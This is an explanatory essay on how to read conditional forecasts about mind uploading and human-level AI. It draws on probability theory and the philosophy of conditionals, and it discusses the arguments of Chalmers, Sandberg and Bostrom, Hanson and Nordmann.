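# Conditional forecasts of mind uploading and human-level AI: does the transition from humans to machines depend on technical feasibility?

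## Uploading, human-level AI and two kinds of forecast

A conditional forecast predicts that an outcome will follow if a condition is met. Many forecasts about the far future take this form. One example is that once engineers can copy brains into computers, people, or at least their work, will move into machines. Two people can reject this forecast for different reasons. One may doubt the condition because they think nobody will ever copy a brain, while the other may doubt the link between condition and outcome because they think hardly anyone would use the technology.

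Forecasts of a transition from humans to machines often involve mind uploading and human-level AI. Mind uploading means emulating a particular person's brain, so that their memories and character run on a computer. Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a human can.

### Whole brain emulation and mind uploading

Mind uploading is a special case of whole brain emulation, which means modelling a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap that researchers still draw on. A team would scan one brain in fine detail and turn the scan into software that, on suitable hardware, would behave much as the original brain did.

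The word "emulation" comes from computer science, and Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from "simulation". A simulation reproduces the outward results of a system. An emulation also reproduces the inner causes of those results. They give a formal version of the distinction. A system S has a state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that takes in the inputs I, while a rule g turns the state into outputs:

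x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Another system T, with its own rules F and G, simulates S if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. T emulates S if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably fail the strict test because they very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

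*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it is missing. By this standard, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is not an upload, even if the family finds it convincing.

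Zanichelli and colleagues also require a "whole" model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents. Work on human brains was still at the proof-of-concept stage when they wrote. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that no existing model of any brain has all the components he thinks an emulation needs.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements in brain emulation, and two of them matter a great deal for forecasting. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but need not match any particular person. An "individual" emulation behaves like one specific brain and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Only the individual kind is mind uploading, so a generic emulation could do a job without anyone having been uploaded. People often use "uploading" loosely for both kinds.

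Two higher levels are an emulation that is conscious and an emulation that really is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine these levels, which they consider poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. The workable standard for forecasting is therefore whether the emulation has the original's memories and character, as far as other people could observe.

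Emulation is a distinct route to machine intelligence if, as one hypothesis holds, its builders would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. They would need a very large inventory of the brain's parts and connections, along with the local rules by which each part changes. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares emulation to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, whereas conventional AI research is more like writing a new program from scratch. The comparison slightly understates what emulation requires, since Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

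### Human-level AI

Tests for human-level AI measure what a system can do, regardless of how it works. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework from Google DeepMind, makes this explicit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with human breadth.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing each AI system with a broad sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Because the framework scores only performance, a machine could pass with an architecture quite unlike a brain.

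Forecasters set different thresholds for human-level AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey that they put online again in 2025, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both surveys call their threshold "high-level machine intelligence", although Müller and Bostrom's is much lower. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

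A single framework can set several thresholds for human-level AI. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system beats the median adult on all ten faculties and another in which it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A system might well fit the first profile long before the second, so a date for human-level AI means little without its definition. Forecasters in late 2026 still had this problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of their timelines, "Different people are talking about different things."

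### The narrow and the broad transition

The phrase "transition from humans to machines" is similarly ambiguous. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that culture and intelligence would soon pass to machines. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) says the machines in his prediction will either supersede humans or turn out to be humans, greatly changed by technology. In the narrow transition, large numbers of human minds move into computers. In the broad transition, machines of any kind, whether or not they run uploaded minds, take over most of the work and decision-making now done by humans.

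The narrow transition, in which large numbers of people move into computers, by definition requires uploading to be technically feasible. The broad transition could happen even if every attempt at uploading failed, because ordinary AI could become good enough for machines to take over most work.

"Technically feasible" here means that achievable engineering can do it. This is a stronger claim than possibility in principle, since, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, a practical computer might not be able to compute everything a brain does even if a computer could in theory. It is a weaker claim than affordability. An upload that cost as much as a space station would be feasible, but few people could afford one.

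So feasibility is necessary for the narrow transition, but how close it comes to being sufficient is an open question. Broderick thinks it is nearly sufficient, at least for some people. He writes that those who believe they would survive the process will "purchase the service the moment it is technically feasible". This conditional forecast is limited to those believers, and it leaves open how many of them there are, what they can pay and whether the law lets them buy the service.

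Even when uploading works, the broad transition can go much further than the narrow one. Suppose one lawyer uploads and her firm runs a million copies of her. Machines now do a great deal of legal work, which counts towards the broad transition, but only one human mind has moved. A forecast about "uploads taking over the economy" may therefore describe a broad transition achieved through uploading, with very little narrow transition.

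The broad transition also differs from human-level AI because it depends on adoption. Grace and colleagues told their respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the dates they collected are for when machines could do every task. Employers and governments might hand the tasks over later, or keep some for people.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

Probability gives an exact way to write all this down. Call the condition X and the outcome Y. The conditional forecast P(Y|X), which one reads as "the probability of Y given X", covers only the futures in which X happens. The unconditional forecast P(Y) covers every future, with X or without it. When X has some chance of happening, the two quantities have a simple relation to the probability that both events occur:

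P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a gale tomorrow. A ferry company cancels its sailing on 90% of days with a gale and on 5% of days without one, for reasons such as engine trouble. Over a hundred days with this forecast, we would expect 18 cancellations on the 20 days with a gale and 4 on the other 80, or 22 in total. The probability of a cancellation given a gale is therefore 90%, while the unconditional probability is 22%. Both figures are correct, but a passenger deciding tonight whether to book a hotel needs the unconditional one.

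The calculation follows the rule of total probability. To get the probability of the outcome, take its probability if the condition holds and multiply by the chance that the condition holds; then take its probability if the condition fails, multiply by the chance of failure, and add the two products. In symbols:

P(Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) + P(Y|not X)P(not X).

For the ferry this is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22.

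The rule also shows how each transition depends on uploading. Let X be the event that mind uploading becomes technically feasible this century, and let Y be the narrow transition within the same century. Y cannot happen without X, so P(Y|not X) is zero, the second product drops out and the rule reduces to P(Y) = P(Y|X)P(X). The narrow transition therefore cannot be more probable than the feasibility of uploading, however eager people are to upload.

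If Y is instead the broad transition, the second product remains and may be the larger of the two. The broad transition could even be just as likely without uploading as with it. P(Y|X) and P(Y|not X) would then be equal, and news that uploading had become feasible would not change the forecast. The forecast of the broad transition therefore depends on uploading only to the extent that these two probabilities differ. In the ferry example, they differ by 85 percentage points. The difference measures how informative X is about Y, but X can be informative without being a cause. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict ferry cancellations but doesn't cause them.

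### Four types of AI prediction

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define a prediction as anything that constrains what one expects of the future. They consider a conditional forecast, "if A, then B will happen", as legitimate as one that gives a date. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call conditional statements valid but narrower predictions. They also sort predictions about AI into four types, which they say will sometimes overlap.

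| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | AI will reach a milestone by a given date | Within a decade of 2011, AIs will be replacing scientists and other thinking professions |
| Scenarios | If certain circumstances arise, certain results will follow | If human-level AI arrives and anyone can copy it easily and run it cheaply, mass unemployment will follow |
| Plans | If someone carries out a particular plan, it will succeed | Engineers can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan |
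| Issues and metastatements | An approach to AI, or the whole field, faces some problem or has some general feature | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge |

Scenarios and plans are the conditional types. Researchers have studied timelines more, and the poor record that Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 comes from the 95 timeline predictions among the 257 AI predictions in their database. Timelines and conditional forecasts are less distinct than they appear in the table, because a dated forecast often applies only under some condition. Grace and colleagues asked for dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Strictly speaking, their timelines are therefore conditional forecasts too, though most readers will take the condition for granted.

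The example of a scenario comes from Hanson's 1994 essay and the example of a plan from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Both concern copying brains, but technical feasibility plays a different part in each. In the plan, the condition is a decision to scan a brain and run the result, and the link is the claim that emulation is feasible. Hanson's scenario takes working emulations as its condition and predicts their effects on wages and population. The claim that people will move into machines once engineers can copy brains is also a scenario. Evidence that the plan would succeed supports only that scenario's condition, not the prediction that people would then move.

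The table's version of the scenario also widens Hanson's condition. Armstrong and colleagues describe a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run. They count any machine with human-comparable cognitive performance as AI, so this includes uploads. Hanson's condition is that uploads work and arrive before anyone has built human-level AI by other means. The wider condition is more likely to come true, so a probability estimated for it would be too high for Hanson's.

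Issues and metastatements usually affect a conditional forecast indirectly, by raising or lowering one of its probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch made the claim about epistemology in the table. If he is right, the problem most affects people who hope to design a mind from scratch. People who copy a brain might avoid it, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right about how little they would need to understand about the brain as a whole.

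## What "once X happens, Y will follow" means

The word "once" makes "People will move into machines once engineers can copy brains" stronger than a conditional forecast. People who say "if engineers copy a human brain" normally don't know whether engineers will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) suggests that this uncertainty is why they say "if". Someone who says "when" instead takes it for granted that engineers will copy one. "Once" does the same and adds that the copying has to come first.

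Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that engineers will copy a human brain this century, and an 80% chance that many people will upload if they do. She can be 80% confident of the "if" sentence but only 24% confident of the "once" sentence, which is right only if both things happen. A writer who says "once" may be willing to defend only the "if" version, so it is worth finding out which one they mean.

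Even with "if" instead of "once", people commonly read the sentence as a material conditional, a conditional probability or a claim about causes. The same person could judge it very differently under each reading without changing any beliefs.

### The material conditional

Introductory logic courses teach that "if X, Y" is false when X happens without Y, and true in every other case. Logicians call a sentence that follows this rule a material conditional. Under this rule, "if you touch that wire, you will get a shock" is true as long as you never touch the wire, even if the wire is dead.

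That sounds odd, but there is a decent argument for the rule. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. You needed only the fact that at least one is red, and the material conditional is equivalent to that fact. The rule also works well in mathematics, where people reason from premises they are certain of.

It works badly for forecasts, because forecasters are rarely certain. Let X be the event that uploading becomes feasible by 2050, and let Y be the event that a million people upload in the ten years after that. Our forecaster now puts P(X) at 0.05 and P(Y|X) at 0.2. The material conditional is false only if X happens without Y, so the probability that it is true is

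1 − (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.96.

She thinks a million people probably won't upload even if the technology works, yet on this reading "if uploading becomes feasible, a million people will upload" is 96% likely to be true. The opposite forecast, that if uploading becomes feasible a million people will *not* upload, is 99% likely to be true (1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99). This reading is useless for forecasting because it makes both a forecast and its opposite nearly certain.

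The figure also rises as the condition becomes less likely, which it should not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which there is a 50% chance of snow and a 20% chance that snow would make a road impassable. The material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" is then 60% likely to be true. If the chance of snow drops to 25%, this rises to 80%, even though the chance that snow would block the road is still 20%. In the same way, every setback in brain scanning would raise the probability assigned to the forecast about a million uploads.

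The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional in lectures in 1967. He argued that such sentences are true but misleading, because the speaker could have said something more informative. Someone who expects uploading never to work, for example, should just say so. Speakers do mislead each other in this way, but the problem also arises for beliefs that no one states. A person who thinks uploading will never work can reasonably disbelieve that it would attract a million customers if it did.

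Frank Jackson later proposed a compromise. He kept the material conditional as the rule for when the sentence is true, but added that people should assert it only when P(Y|X) is high. Philosophers can still dispute this account, but a forecaster can mostly ignore the dispute, since Jackson and his critics would both have her use P(Y|X).

### Conditional probability

That number comes from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. In 1929 he wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p will, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and judging q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. From 1965 Ernest Adams built a theory of conditionals on it. The theory's central claim, Adams's thesis, is that a person should accept "if X, Y" to the degree P(Y|X).

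The forecaster can apply the test by dividing up her probabilities. She gives 1% to uploading becoming feasible and a million people using it, 4% to it becoming feasible without a million users, and 95% to it not becoming feasible. To suppose that it becomes feasible, she sets the 95% aside. The first outcome makes up 1% of the remaining 5%, so her conditional forecast is 20%. If discouraging lab results lead her to halve both of the smaller figures, the conditional forecast is still 20%. Neuroscientists can therefore debate whether uploading will become feasible while economists separately debate how likely it is to reach a million users if it does.

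The test works only if X has some chance of happening. If someone is certain that uploading is impossible, no futures remain once she sets aside those without it, and calculating P(Y|X) would require dividing by zero. She can still say what would have happened in a world where uploading worked, but that is a different kind of judgement from a conditional forecast.

P(Y|X) is not the probability that the proposition "if X happens, Y will" is true, though it is natural to assume so. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) reviews and extends a proof of this that the philosopher David Lewis had published ten years earlier. The simplest version of the proof takes only a few lines.

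Suppose there is such a proposition, and write it X → Y. Its probability has to equal P(Y|X) for anyone with coherent beliefs, including people who have just learned something new. By the rule of total probability,

P(X → Y) = P(X → Y | Y)P(Y) + P(X → Y | not Y)P(not Y).

Someone who has learned that Y is true is certain of Y, and stays certain of it when she supposes X. So P(X → Y | Y) is 1. Someone who has learned that Y is false gives it no chance, with or without X, so P(X → Y | not Y) is 0. Putting these values into the equation gives

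P(X → Y) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y).

But we assumed that P(X → Y) equals P(Y|X). It follows that P(Y|X) = P(Y), so learning that X happened wouldn't change the probability of Y. The proof works for any X that could happen either with or without Y, so hardly anything could be evidence for anything else. In the ferry example, the chance of a cancellation would have to stay at 22% in a gale, when in fact it rises to 90%.

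Philosophers call this a triviality result because the assumption holds only for people with trivially simple beliefs, who never give positive probability to more than two incompatible possibilities. So P(Y|X) is not, in general, the probability of any single proposition. It relates two propositions, and a forecaster has to keep track of both. She can't list "if uploading becomes feasible, a million people will upload" as a possible event and wait to see whether it comes true, because if uploading never becomes feasible, there will be nothing to check.

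Lewis also proved versions of the result that allow for two objections. One is that "not Y" may be too vague to be all that a person learns, and the other is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. He accepted that his results do not rule out a proposal that X → Y stands for different propositions for people who assign different probabilities. But then two forecasters who gave different figures for "if uploading works, people will use it" might not be disagreeing about the same thing.

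Forecasters need not stop using P(Y|X) because of this. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the triviality results don't even give a reason to reject Adams's thesis. In his view, the arguments against it rely on an implausibly strong standard for what counts as a requirement of rationality, which Lewis himself later dropped in other contexts.

Another response is to deny that every conditional is either true or false. In 1936 Bruno de Finetti proposed that "if X, Y" is true if both happen, false if X happens without Y, and neither if X doesn't happen, like a bet on Y that is called off if X doesn't happen. The conditional's probability is then the chance that it is true, given that it is either true or false. For our forecaster this is 1% out of 5%, or 20% again. Lewis once made a similar proposal, which treats X as something the sentence presupposes.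 Wolfgang Schwarz considers Lewis's proposal incomplete but argues, against another philosopher's objection, that it escapes the triviality results.

### "Given X" and "because of X"

P(Y|X) doesn't measure whether X causes Y, because X can be good evidence for Y without causing it, like the falling barometer in the ferry example. But many people will take "once uploading is cheap, machines will do most of the work" to mean that cheap uploading causes the automation.

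A standard pair of examples about the Kennedy assassination shows how much the two ideas can differ. Nearly everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody certainly killed him. Far fewer accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because it suggests that a second gunman was waiting. The first is an indicative conditional and the second is a counterfactual. Dorothy Edgington (2008) notes that philosophers use counterfactuals in accounts of causation and rational decision, and that they disagree about whether one theory can cover both kinds of conditional. They also disagree about how to classify sentences with "will", such as "if uploading works, people will use it", so the grammar of a forecast doesn't settle whether it is causal.

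Suppose that rapid progress in AI would make two things more likely. It would help engineers to make uploading cheap, and it would also lead to mass automation by ordinary AI. Suppose too that uploading itself has no effect on automation. Imagine 200 equally likely futures, half of them with rapid progress:

| | Cheap uploading | Cheap uploading and mass automation | No cheap uploading | Mass automation without cheap uploading |
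|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress (100 futures) | 60 | 54 | 40 | 36 |
| Slow AI progress (100 futures) | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| All futures (200) | 70 | 56 | 130 | 54 |

Mass automation happens in 56 of the 70 futures with cheap uploading (80%), but in only 54 of the 130 without it (about 42%). So learning that uploading had become cheap should make us much more confident that mass automation was coming. But within each row, the chance of automation is the same whether or not uploading is cheap. It is 90% with rapid progress and 20% with slow progress.

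Which figure matters depends on the decision. A pension fund that learns that uploading has become cheap should plan around the 80%, since it only needs a good prediction. A government that hopes to prevent mass automation by banning uploading needs the causal figure. Here the ban would leave the chance of automation unchanged at 55%, the average over all 200 futures.

Philosophers draw the same distinction between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking that it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Solange, who attends only good seminars. What she says in the discussion may make them good, or she may just be good at choosing them. Her presence is evidence of a good seminar either way, but inviting her would help only in the first case.

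Causal claims also need a way to decide which imaginary world to consider. Robert Stalnaker's influential 1968 answer is the world in which X happens and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one. This can give strange results if we use it to estimate probabilities. Suppose we draw one straw from a hundred, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if the straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? Ten straws are over 10 cm and only one of them is under 15 cm, so the answer seems to be 10%. Stalnaker's method appears to give 91%, because the 11 cm straw already qualifies and the smallest change that makes any of the 90 short straws longer than 10 cm turns it into the 11 cm one.

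Forecasts about uploading could go wrong in the same way. The smallest change to today's world that makes uploading feasible might be a single, very expensive machine that barely works. Someone who pictures that machine and asks how many people would use it has considered only one possible future. P(Y|X) also covers futures in which uploading is cheap and reliable when it first becomes feasible, and it weights each future by its probability.

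### Necessary and sufficient conditions

To ask whether the transition *depends* on technical feasibility is usually to ask whether feasibility is necessary for it. "Once uploading is feasible, the transition will happen" makes the different claim that feasibility is sufficient. X is sufficient for Y if X never happens without Y, and necessary for Y if Y never happens without X. Each claim rules out one of the four possible combinations:

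| | The transition happens | The transition doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Uploading is feasible** | Consistent with both claims | Feasibility isn't sufficient |
| **Uploading isn't feasible** | Feasibility isn't necessary | Consistent with both claims |

The bottom left cell is empty for the narrow transition, but it may well be the most likely outcome for the broad one. The "once" sentence rules out only the top right cell, so it implies nothing about what happens if uploading proves impossible. If X is sufficient for Y, P(Y|X) is 1, and if X is necessary for Y, P(Y|not X) is 0. Real cases usually fall in between, and giving the two probabilities is more useful than arguing about whether X is sufficient or necessary.

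Textbooks often add that if X is sufficient for Y, then Y is necessary for X. This is logically correct, but it can sound absurd because it describes what we can infer, while causes usually run only one way. "If you touch me, I'll scream" doesn't mean that I have to scream before you can touch me. Similarly, if feasible uploading always led to a transition, the transition would be a "necessary condition" of feasibility in the textbook sense, but engineers would not have to wait for it before they could make uploading work.

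Feasibility may also be a cause of the broad transition without being necessary or sufficient for it. J. L. Mackie described causes of this kind in 1965. A short circuit that starts a house fire isn't sufficient for the fire, because something flammable also has to be nearby. It isn't necessary either, because a dropped cigarette could have started a fire too. But it is an essential part of *one* set of conditions that together are sufficient. Feasible uploading could have the same role in a set that also includes low prices, laws that allow copying and employers who want copies. Together, these conditions might lead to machines taking over most work. Without feasible uploading, the transition couldn't happen this way, but it could still happen through ordinary AI.

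### Deadlines, thresholds and provisos

A forecaster who has chosen to estimate P(Y|X) still has to define X and Y exactly. The usual statements about uploading leave much of both undefined.

Conditional forecasts rarely give a deadline. Without one, "People will move into machines" can never be proved wrong, because it could still happen later. A deadline can also cause trouble if it is a fixed date. Suppose the forecast is that a billion people will have uploaded by 2100. If uploading becomes feasible in 2040, they have sixty years to do it, but if it becomes feasible in 2095, they have only five. A single value of P(Y|X) would average over these very different cases. It is usually better to count from when the condition is met and forecast what will happen within, say, thirty years.

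The threshold for X is often vague too. "Engineers can copy brains" might mean that one laboratory has copied one volunteer at enormous cost, or that any adult can upload safely for the price of a car. A stricter threshold makes X less likely to happen, but makes Y more likely to follow if it does. If X means that uploading is safe, cheap, legal and popular, the forecast that many people will upload once X happens is true almost by definition.

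Finally, most forecasts come with provisos, which are extra conditions such as "barring a war". Adding a condition can make a likely outcome unlikely. A match will very likely light if you strike it, but very likely won't if you dip it in water first. Similarly, a forecaster might think that working uploads would probably lead to mass uploading, but that working uploads *and* a worldwide ban would not. If she adds "barring a ban", she is now forecasting P(Y | X and no ban), which should be higher than P(Y | X) if a ban would keep people from uploading. This is fine if she adds the proviso in advance, but it is an excuse if she adds it only after the forecast has failed.

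A forecast that fills these gaps might read, "If by the end of 2060 a team has scanned one person's brain and run an emulation with that person's memories and character, at least ten million people will upload within the next thirty years, unless a disaster kills a tenth of humanity first." People could still disagree about how to test for memories and character. But the forecast would clearly be wrong if, for example, a ban kept the number of uploads below ten million, because its only exception is for a disaster.

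### Chalmers's premises and their defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to argue carefully with a proviso. His subject is the idea that machines could design better machines, which would design better ones still, until they far surpassed us. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

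1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. He chose generous limits because several earlier predictions of such machines within decades had been too optimistic. I. J. Good, for instance, had expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Generous limits make the premises easier to accept, but no one alive in 2010 could expect to live long enough to see those premises proved false.

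Chalmers's "within centuries" is a deadline, so AI++ arriving next year would also meet it. Jesse Prinz (2013), in a reply, misread it as meaning that AI++ would not arrive within the lifetime of anyone then living. In 2010, Chalmers thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100.

One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise is based on brain emulation. The human brain is a machine, we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and if we emulate it, there will be AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. Each step has had well-known opponents. J. R. Lucas argued that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind or intelligence. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring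 intelligence, for this argument, only by behaviour. He replies to the others that AI need not be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on special quantum processes, engineers could try to build a machine that uses them too.

The emulation argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Having the *capacity* to emulate a brain is close to what "technically feasible" means here, and people don't do everything that is feasible. Chalmers fills the gap with the proviso, assuming that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater is anything that prevents humans or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Motivational defeaters include a general lack of interest and deliberate prevention, for example by law or military force. Situational defeaters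 include disasters, such as nuclear war, and resource shortages.

Chalmers counts only obstacles to *using* a capacity as defeaters. He agrees that if anything that prevents AI++ counted, his conclusion would be nearly trivial, since anything will happen unless something stops it. Suppose that machines more intelligent than us try to design better ones, with every resource they need, and get diminishing returns. A 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and progress levels off far short of AI++. The third premise would then be false, because no defeater is involved.

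Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and says that the choice matters little for his purposes. It matters more to someone judging a forecast afterwards. If AI+ arrives and its progress then stalls for lack of electricity, a believer can call the shortage a defeater, while a sceptic can say that the premise failed.

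Readers can also forget the proviso when they repeat the conclusion. Prinz points out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on how likely the defeaters are. If there were a 90% chance of AI++ without defeaters and an even chance that a defeater would prevent it, the unconditional forecast would be 45%. Chalmers doesn't give a figure for defeaters. He thinks motivational ones are the most likely, but that it is far from obvious there will be any. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

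Emulation is also a special case for the second premise. Chalmers expects AI+ to follow AI because most ways of building AI are "extendible", meaning that engineers can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but emulation probably isn't, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Someone could therefore accept "if there is AI, there will soon be AI+" in general but doubt it for a world where the only AI is an emulation. Chalmers thinks the premise holds even there, since researchers could run emulations faster, modify them or learn from them how thinking works. But he accepts that improving on emulation would then require some other method.

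His proviso doesn't transfer easily to the narrow transition. One capable team that wants to build AI is enough to produce it, so it is reasonable to set aside the unusual case in which nobody wants to. The narrow transition requires large numbers of people to want to upload, and whether they would is one of the main things in dispute. "Once uploading is feasible, people will upload, absent a lack of interest" means little more than that people who want to upload and can do so will. It is fair to exclude wars and perhaps bans from a forecast of the narrow transition, but if ordinary reluctance keeps people from uploading, the forecast is wrong.

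## The objection that an uncertain "if" gets treated as a fact

A writer can state a conditional forecast correctly and still mislead readers by then treating the condition as certain to be met. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thought that many ethicists were doing this with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts hoped it would lead to implants that sharpen the mind and tiny machines that repair ageing cells, and ethicists were already debating who should have them.

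### From "if" to "when"

Nordmann calls the mistake the "if and then" syndrome, in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". A writer supposes that some technology will exist and derives a consequence from it, such as a new injustice. The writer then asks readers to deal with that consequence now, as if someone had established that the technology was coming.

One of his examples is the debate about access to human enhancement. If people could buy much better memories, it would be reasonable to ask whether everyone had a right to them. But some writers say we have to settle the question today to be prepared when the technology arrives. They have replaced "if" with "when" without giving any reason to expect the technology.

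Immortality is a more extreme case. Nordmann accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to a shortened version of this argument, in which anyone who doubts that research can soon make us immortal is complicit in murder. The shortened version treats doubt about the facts as a moral failing and creates a duty to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed. But the wording of that version is Nordmann's own. The closest remark he quotes is from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who says that saving people by defeating ageing is no different from saving them with medicine. De Grey's remark doesn't accuse doubters of anything, so the example helps explain the error but is weak evidence that anyone made it.

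Nordmann has better evidence of writers making an unlikely condition look likely. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that no existing trend leads from controlling a device by concentrating to transmitting thoughts. He also quotes a *Guardian* article which said that a forecast of routine brain implants within 30 years was not far-fetched, because such scenarios had caused fierce debate and were occupying many scientists. The article thus used a debate about the consequences of implants as evidence that implants were coming.

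Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if current trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and how to stop them, and nobody began to work out an ethics for life under water. He wants people to examine the condition in the same way for other technologies, and to distinguish what is physically possible from what engineers can build. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting with him, lists some of his proposals, including a report by an academy of science on whether molecular manufacturing, which means building products molecule by molecule, is a real possibility.

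### The error in terms of probability

Someone who makes this mistake has read P(Y|X) as if it were P(Y). The rule of total probability shows how much difference that makes:

P(Y|X) − P(Y) = P(not X) × [P(Y|X) − P(Y|not X)].

The error is large when the condition is unlikely and the outcome depends heavily on it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that uploading becomes feasible this century, and a 60% chance that large numbers of people upload if it does. This narrow transition then has a 3% chance of happening, so a reader who forgets the "if" overestimates it twentyfold. The error matters little for the broad transition if ordinary AI could cause it without uploading. If machines have a 60% chance of taking over most work with uploading and a 55% chance without it, the unconditional forecast is about 55%, and the reader is wrong by less than five percentage points.

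Some arguments leave out more than one probability. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, divides Nordmann's examples into a technology, its use and an issue that the use would raise. In one of them, engineers connect brains directly to machines, people use the machines to read minds, and this threatens privacy. A brain–machine connection might work without being able to read thoughts. If there were a 20% chance of the connection and a 25% chance that, if built, it would allow mind-reading, the threat to privacy would have a probability of only 5%. Urueña concludes that the "ifs" need scrutiny. He also points out that people can make the opposite mistake and treat the effects of climate change as an abstract possibility rather than as real.

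Nordmann's own handling of human-level AI shows how hard it is to judge a condition. In a 2006 essay, Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so he thought it important to consider that such machines might exist by then. His argument needed only a probability too high to ignore. Nordmann took him to be arguing that we should take anything seriously if we can't be sure it is impossible, which would be a bad argument, since ignorance about X is not evidence that X is likely. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", but neither he nor Bostrom estimated its probability. By late 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI well before 2050.

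### Competition for attention

Even a writer who always treats the "if" as uncertain may be spending time on the wrong problem. Nordmann describes ethical concern as a scarce resource, an argument he developed with Arie Rip, a researcher in science and technology policy. When they published *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were discussing implants that could read thoughts, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which could already help patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities.

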